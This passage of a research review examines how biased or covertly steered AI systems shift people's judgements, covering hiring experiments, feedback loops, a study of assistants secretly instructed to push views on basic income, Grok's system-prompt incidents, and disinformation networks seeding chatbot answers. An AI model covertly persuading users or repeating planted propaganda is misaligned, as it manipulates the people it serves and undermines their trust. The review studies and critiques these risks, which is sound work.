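(2 × 0.904 + 1 × 0.096) / 3 = 0.63

or 63%, compared with about 50% without advice. The most it could have been was 67%. Following the advice also cost participants nothing, because the candidates were equally good. The experiment therefore shows that people let a biased AI break ties, but not that they would reject a better candidate because of it. Professional recruiters might also behave differently from people in an online study.

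Thinking the advice was poor did not fully protect participants from its influence. When it recommended only non-white men for high-status jobs, participants who called it poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates.

The University of Washington also reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. This result is weak support for using such tests in training. The 13% is an overall shift towards candidates who don't fit racial stereotypes, and none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The result also doesn't show that the test made people follow the AI less.

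### Learning a bias over many rounds

Someone who works with a biased AI for a long time might start to make biased judgements even before seeing its answer. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, using image systems rather than language models.

The researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. They then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it answered "sad" 65% of the time.

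Another 50 people judged 300 sets of faces with this program. Each time they gave their own answer, saw the program's, and could then change theirs. The share of "sad" judgments among their initial answers rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such rise. When the researchers presented the program as a human partner, the share reached only 55%, so the program seems to have had more influence when people believed it was an AI.

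The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. Suppose 53% of the training labels are "sad" and the faces give no clue to which ones. A program that answers "sad" 53% of the time will match the labels in

0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2%

of cases, but one that *always* answers "sad" will match 53%. Training rewards the program for matching the labels, so it learns the more extreme rule. When Glickman and Sharot trained the program on random labels with this slight tilt, it answered "sad" every time. When they used accurate labels with the same tilt, its bias stayed at 3 points.

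Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but their main experiment covered only one pass, from people to a program and back to people. They did not train a new program on the second group's answers to see whether the bias grew again. They also leave open how long the acquired bias lasts.

In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots was going to the right. A program that overestimated this by 25 points raised people's estimates by only about 2 points over 30 rounds. An accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the researchers measured equal influence from both.

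The last experiment tested a bias that Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, already had. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Before and after viewing some of these images, participants were shown six faces of different races and sexes and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. The share of white men among their choices rose from 32% to 38%, but it did not rise in a control group that saw abstract patterns.

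### Recruiters on a real platform

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a text-matching program lists 100 candidates. Recruiters can choose whether to check this list before searching the database. The data cover 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025.

Their measure is the share of available women whom recruiters contacted, divided by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means that recruiters were equally likely to contact women and men, and 0.8 means that they were 80% as likely to contact a woman as a man.

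| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|
| Program alone (its top-ranked candidates) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who checked the list | 0.854 |

The recruiters' choices differed from the program's, even among candidates on its list. The ratio was 0.791 for those they contacted from the list and 0.876 for those they later found in their own searches. Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the program produce fairer results together than either does alone.

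The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the table suggests, because recruiters chose which lists to check. The program's own top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 for the checked vacancies and 0.699 overall, which implies roughly 0.68 for the skipped ones. The checked vacancies may therefore have been ones for which it was easier to find women, and this could explain much of the gap between 0.813 and 0.854. (The paper's text gives that gap as 0.063, but the averages differ by 0.041.)

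The ratio compares all the women and men in the database, whatever their occupation, so it can fall below 1 if more vacancies are for electricians than for nurses, even when recruiters treat equally suitable women and men alike. Recruiters could not see candidates' names, photographs or sex in the search results, which makes it less likely that they were deliberately balancing their lists.

These results do not contradict the résumé experiment, where participants could see signs of race and had to choose from five people, whereas the Danish recruiters could look for other candidates. A human reviewer may be a better safeguard when the job includes searching beyond the AI's suggestions. Only an experiment that randomly assigns recruiters to choose from the AI's suggestions or to search beyond them could confirm this.

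### Compared with open persuasion

Slanted writing help seems to move opinions about as much as some openly persuasive chatbots do. In the 2023 experiment, the share of people who said social media is good was 10 percentage points higher among those who had the favourable assistant than in the control group. Steered chatbots in the study by Aldahoul and colleagues had a similar effect, about one person in ten. In the later autocomplete study, opinions shifted by almost half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 12% of the range. This is close to the shift of 11.8 points out of 100 that GPT-4o produced in the British persuasion experiments.

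These comparisons are rough because the topics, scales and control groups differ. Still, participants in the British conversations talked for nine minutes on average with a model that was trying to persuade them. Participants in the 2023 writing experiment spent about six minutes on the whole task, and most believed the assistant was balanced. Fisher and colleagues' budget exercise falls between these two settings, since people had a task but also discussed it with a slanted model.

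### How strong the planted biases were

Jakesch and colleagues gave their writing assistant a strong slant to find out what such a tool *could* do, and 86% of the complete sentences it suggested supported the intended side. Ordinary models are much less one-sided. In the study by Aldahoul and colleagues, most of their answers to real users' political questions were neutral. Neither writing experiment shows how much an assistant without a deliberate slant would shift people's views. Still, Naaman considers deliberately built-in bias "a very plausible scenario", in a statement quoted by Scientific American.

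The severe bias in the résumé experiment was an artificial extreme, but the moderate bias came from tests of three real models that rank documents by how well they match a job description. An earlier University of Washington study found that models ranking résumés favoured white-associated names 85% of the time. The chat models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested had much smaller racial biases, of 2 to 6 percentage points, and favoured minorities. If people fully copied a bias of that size, their choices would shift by only a few points. Wilson and colleagues would have needed a much larger experiment to detect such a shift. But at an employer with 10,000 applicants, a 4-point difference in approval rates could change the outcome for hundreds of them.

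## Evidence from ordinary use

Outside experiments, people mostly ask assistants about work, school and everyday tasks. A slanted model can affect their politics only if a political subject comes up, so the practical risk depends on how often that happens and whether a passing remark from an assistant can change anyone's mind.

### Eight weeks with a covertly slanted assistant

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chat platform with web search, voice mode and most other features of a commercial assistant. They e-mailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. Participants could import a summary of their preferences written by the assistant they already used. The default model was DeepSeek V3.2, but participants could switch to Claude Sonnet 5.

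During the first four weeks, participants got used to the platform by doing paid weekly tasks, such as planning a trip or fact-checking a political claim. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for the next eight weeks and paid them $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations on any subject. The experiment was about universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment from the government to everyone.

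| Group | People | Assistant during the eight weeks | Chat inside the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Argued against the user's view of basic income | About autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | About autumn |
| Open | 632 | Unmodified | Argued against the user's view of basic income |

Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians in both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or automation. In the covert group, the assistant's system prompt contained instructions to add one or two sentences for or against basic income when a natural opening came up, at most once per conversation, and otherwise not to mention it. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked whether each mention seemed natural, and the platform deleted closing paragraphs in which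 the mention seemed forced.

After eight weeks, the covert group's views had moved 0.034 standard deviations towards the assistant's side, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. The researchers also treated one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical ballot measure. Covert persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

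The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.069, and it counts as statistically significant because the researchers had registered a one-sided test in advance. The interval for the imaginary vote runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Weekly surveys with a single question about basic income showed no detectable effect in any week and no clear growth over time. This is some evidence that small nudges don't build up, at least over two months and at this low dose.

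### Why so little happened

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They therefore added an economics story to the platform's daily digest on 9 September, and a week later they added suggested questions about economics to the home page. All three groups got both features, so the comparison stayed fair. By the end, the assistant had mentioned basic income to 60% of the covert group. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken 11 more weeks.

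The average of 0.034 therefore includes many people who never saw a word about basic income. If the instruction affected only those who did, the effect on them was

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.06

standard deviations. Velez and colleagues make a stricter version of this calculation, because some mentions did not argue the assigned side. Being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing such an argument by 51 percentage points, which gives 0.068 (interval 0.000 to 0.136). Both figures are still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so scarce exposure explains only part of the gap.

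The covert arguments were also short. The sentences that named basic income had a median total of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Participants who read any argument for the assigned side had about 2.7 such conversations each, so a typical member of this group may have read around 150 words on the subject in eight weeks.

Timing probably matters too. People in the open group answered the questions again as soon as their chat ended, while people in the covert group might have read the assistant's last remark weeks earlier. In the British persuasion experiments, about 40% of the original shift remained after a month. At that rate, the open conversation's effect would shrink from 0.36 to about 0.14, roughly twice the estimate for people who read a covert argument. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later that could have tested this, but they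 dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

A comparison they made afterwards is consistent with this result. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation with an opening to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey. Among them, the covert effect was 0.099, or 0.14 per person who heard an argument. These respondents used the platform differently from the rest, so the estimate is only suggestive.

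Velez and colleagues also report that more exposure did not produce more persuasion. They used each participant's earlier conversations to predict how many openings would arise. The third with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, yet their views moved by about the same amount. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if every persuasive conversation had the same effect, the top third should have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations further, a difference the study was too small to detect reliably.

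### A hidden instruction on a topic people did discuss

A side experiment on the same platform shows that hidden instructions can work when people discuss the topic at length. In July, before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with one of two randomly assigned versions of the assistant. One version argued that social media is good for mental health, and the other gave a balanced account. Neither revealed its instructions.

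People who used the favourable version ended up 0.17 standard deviations more positive about social media. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and had almost disappeared after nine weeks. The effect on one belief lasted longer, and eight weeks after the instructions were removed, they were still about 0.1 standard deviations less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

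The researchers use this result to show that their kind of prompt can persuade, and that the main experiment's small effect was not due to a badly written instruction. But the July instruction was considerably stronger. It told the assistant not to volunteer any harms, to steer the conversation back to the benefits if the user mentioned one, and to word its web searches to find favourable evidence. The instruction on basic income allowed a sentence or two in passing. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of discussing a topic directly from the effect of a more forceful prompt.

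### Whether users noticed

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say the platform was biased (0.12 standard deviations) and that it was trying to persuade them (0.13). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion would hurt a company's business by driving some users away.

The drop in willingness to continue looks small in the study's data, at 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The covert group also trusted the platform as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, so a company might accept the drop. It would probably be larger if the company pushed harder, because participants were far more likely to call the open conversation biased.

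Velez and colleagues also argue that outsiders could catch a company doing this, since the persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. An auditor could send the same questions every week and look for changes in the answers. This works best if the company pushes everyone in the same direction. The assistant in the experiment argued against basic income with 903 people and for it with 519, depending on what each person already believed. An auditor could have missed much of this manipulation by measuring only the assistant's average stance, but would have noticed the change by counting how often basic income came up.

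### What the experiment leaves open

The study covers one issue on which few people have firm views. The researchers expect smaller effects on a polarized issue or in a prominent election, where people's views are harder to change. They also think that paying people to chat and suggesting economic topics created more opportunities for influence than ordinary use would.

Other features of the study suggest that it may understate how persuasive such an assistant could be. The researchers deliberately kept the assistant restrained and changed only its system prompt, whereas a company could also train a model to be more persuasive or have it draw on slanted sources. Participants had used the platform for only about four weeks before the covert persuasion began, and the consent form had told them that they might see persuasive material, which may have put some on their guard.

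The models did not argue both sides equally well. In early tests with the first draft of the instruction, they raised basic income in 8 of 40 conversations when told to support it, but in only 2 of 40 when told to oppose it. The researchers revised the wording to even this out, but a gap remained. Arguments against basic income often began by listing its benefits. This may help explain why users who opposed basic income moved further towards it (0.057 standard deviations) than supporters moved away from it (0.022). Someone trying to steer users covertly might therefore find some positions harder to promote than others.

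A small effect could still matter if it reached enough people. If an assistant had 20 million users who vote, and covert persuasion shifted 1% of them, that would be 200,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. But the 20 million is invented, and the study's results are consistent with a true shift of zero or of more than 3%.

The experiment also can't show whether the usual left lean of chat models affects people over time. Every group used the same two models, so any such lean reached all of them equally. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to assistants with different leans to measure its effect.

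### How often politics comes up

Anthropic has published several counts of political conversations with Claude, and they differ widely because they count different things. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses the company's public data from April and May 2026, which sort conversations by main subject. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations from one week in September and includes any that touch on politics, policy or social issues. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives figures for Election Day.

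| Period in 2026 | Conversations counted | Share of US conversations |
|---|---|---|
| April–May | Mainly about politics or public records | About 0.5% |
| 21–27 September | Touching on politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| 21–27 September | About elections or voting | 0.51% |
| 21–27 September | Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Election Day | Touching on politics | About 10% |
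| Election Day | About elections or voting | More than 5% |

In spring, politics ranked 66th of 189 subjects, tied with home furnishing. About half of the political conversations produced an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. In September, users asked for voting advice in about 25 of the 250,000 conversations (0.01%).

Elections increase the share of conversations that are about politics. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* compares eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later. The share rose by about 0.1 percentage points (20%) in the states with primaries and barely changed in the others. The general election had a much larger effect. Conversations about elections or voting were about ten times as common on Election Day as in late September.

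Other topics on which a company might want to steer people rarely come up. On the platform built by Velez and colleagues, 0.04% of conversations were about abortion, 0.3% about immigration, 0.7% about the war in Iran and 1.8% about economic problems.

Surveys suggest much wider use. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 21% of American adults said they had used AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, or planned to. The polling centre AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 2,140 adults for its September poll, which had a margin of error of 2.9 points. A few weeks later, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that 8% of adults were using chatbots for this purpose, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026).

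The 13-point gap is too large to be sampling error. The wording probably explains much of it, because the first figure includes people who only planned to use AI, some of whom may never have done so. Both figures are compatible with the low shares in Anthropic's data, since the surveys count people and Anthropic counts conversations. Someone who has one conversation about a ballot measure and 199 about other things counts as a political user in a survey, but only 0.5% of their conversations are political.

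In a March 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* found that 63% were uncomfortable with a chatbot helping them choose a candidate. About 56% said they never used chatbots to learn about politics.

Velez and colleagues are somewhat reassured that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and therefore the hardest to persuade. That is plausible for conversations about presidents and parties. But Anthropic found that users were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures, where even an engaged voter may know almost nothing. In these contests, voters would have the fewest existing beliefs to weigh against a slanted answer.

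The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that during the primaries, a self-described liberal Democrat in Los Angeles asked Claude for links to progressive groups and for strategic voting options, because she wanted to stop the Republican candidate for mayor. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than another candidate, Nithya Raman. The case shows that an assistant will sometimes name a candidate when a user asks for tactical help. It isn't evidence of slant, because the voter had stated her aim.

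### How many ordinary answers are biased

The main estimate for live use, from OpenAI's own grader, is that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That is fewer than 100,000 responses in every billion.

Anthropic's counts allow a rough estimate of the rate among political answers. If ChatGPT's users discuss politics as often as Claude's did, and a response is about as likely to be political as a conversation, the upper limit works out as follows:

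- 0.01% / 5.75% ≈ 0.2% of answers that touch on politics
- 0.01% / 0.5% = 2% of answers that are mainly about politics

These rates are much lower than those other graders have found. For example, the three AI graders used by Aldahoul and colleagues labelled about 19% of the original GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers liberal or conservative. If 0.5% of all responses are mainly political and 19% of those lean liberal or conservative, about 0.1% of all responses lean, which is ten times OpenAI's upper limit.

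Newer models may be more balanced, but the definitions of bias probably account for much of the difference. A user who asks for an essay in favour of gun control should get one that leans left. The three graders would label it liberal, while OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as bias only if the user did not ask for it. OpenAI also doesn't say how high a response has to score to count as showing "signs" of bias. So the 0.01% is best read as an estimate of how often ChatGPT breaks OpenAI's own rules.

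### Grok in May and July 2025

An average over ordinary traffic would show little about what happens when a company suddenly changes its model's instructions. The best-known examples involve Grok, which xAI runs as a standalone assistant and as an account that replies to posts on the social network X.

Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects, from baseball to sinus treatments. Users noticed at once because the claims were irrelevant to their questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorization to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company undid the change, started publishing Grok's system prompts, and promised to review edits more strictly.

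In July, xAI itself added an instruction to Grok's published prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and temporarily stopped the account from replying in text. It later blamed a separate code update that had been live for about 16 hours. According to xAI, this update had brought in old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, and Grok had echoed users' extremist posts.

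The May change was meant to spread a particular political message, and it failed because Grok inserted that message everywhere. The July changes concerned tone and style, and xAI apparently did not foresee how they would affect the content. An instruction that looks harmless can therefore change a chatbot's politics without the company intending it.

Both incidents came to light quickly because Grok's replies on X are public and the content was outrageous. It would be harder to notice an assistant leaving out some of the arguments on one side when it discussed taxes in private conversations. The known cases are probably the clumsiest ones, so they are a poor guide to how often companies or their employees try to steer a chatbot. Publishing system prompts makes some changes easier to spot, but it doesn't reveal a slant that comes from training, and outsiders have to trust that the published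 prompt is the one in use.

### Partisan websites as sources

Slant can also come from outside the company, through web search. Assistants increasingly search the web before they answer, and their answers then depend on what they find. Tests run without web search miss this slant, and OpenAI excluded behaviour tied to web search from its evaluation.

Before the 2026 midterms, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested whether seven chatbots cited websites that look like local newspapers but belong to political networks. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source mentioned in the text.

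Alaska's Senate race shows how little a site's name reveals about its owner. The Alaska Independent belongs to the left-leaning American Independent Media, and The Alaska Navigator belongs to One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans. The Juneau Independent, an unrelated local news outlet, reported who was behind the two sites. A voter who saw all three names under a chatbot's answer could not tell from the names which one was the local news outlet.

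The rates for individual chatbots ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT (17 answers) to 29.2% for Grok (7 answers). Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so although the difference between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, the one between Claude (12 answers) and Gemini (10 answers) could easily be due to chance.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, although the test covered six sites of each kind. The difference may reflect how much each side published rather than a preference for left-leaning sources. NewsGuard points out that the progressive networks published far more often during the period, so a search had more of their articles to find. A chatbot with no political preference would still pass on the slant of whichever side publishes the most, and a campaign could exploit this by publishing more.

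The 48.2% figure does not apply to election questions in general, because NewsGuard wrote its prompts with these 12 sites in mind. Questions about other races might lead to such sites much less often. The audit counted citations rather than errors or one-sided answers, and a partisan site can correctly report the date of a debate. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, because it sells a browser extension that shows its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. These concerns do not change the finding that users who got a partisan source almost never learned that it was partisan.

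### The dispute over the Pravda network

Some publishers appear to write for chatbots more than for people. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a NewsGuard report on Pravda, a Moscow-based network that fills the web with false claims. According to NewsGuard, the network mainly aims to influence chatbots' answers. If this works, users read false claims in the chatbot's own words and may never see the original site.

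In an earlier test, in 2024, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false stories from a different Russian network, which ran 167 websites posing as local news outlets. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their responses. Lawfare argues that it is more dangerous for AI to absorb and repeat such stories than to create false content itself, because companies are building the same models into search engines, business software and public services.

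Sceptics accept that chatbots sometimes repeat these claims but doubt that the network influences chatbots much. They think the main cause is a shortage of good information. If no reliable outlet has covered the subject of a false story, the propaganda site may be the only match for a search, so the chatbot uses it. On a subject with plenty of reliable reporting, the same site would make little difference.

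The two sides recommend different remedies. If the network can influence answers on any subject, companies should identify and block its sites. If it succeeds only where reliable sources are missing, blocking will help less than better reporting on neglected subjects, since other unreliable sites could replace the blocked ones.

The existing tests don't show how much this matters to users, because the auditors asked about stories they already knew were false. A rate of one third is alarming only if many people ask such questions. Companies could find out by counting how often answers in ordinary traffic cite these networks, as Anthropic did for political conversations in general.
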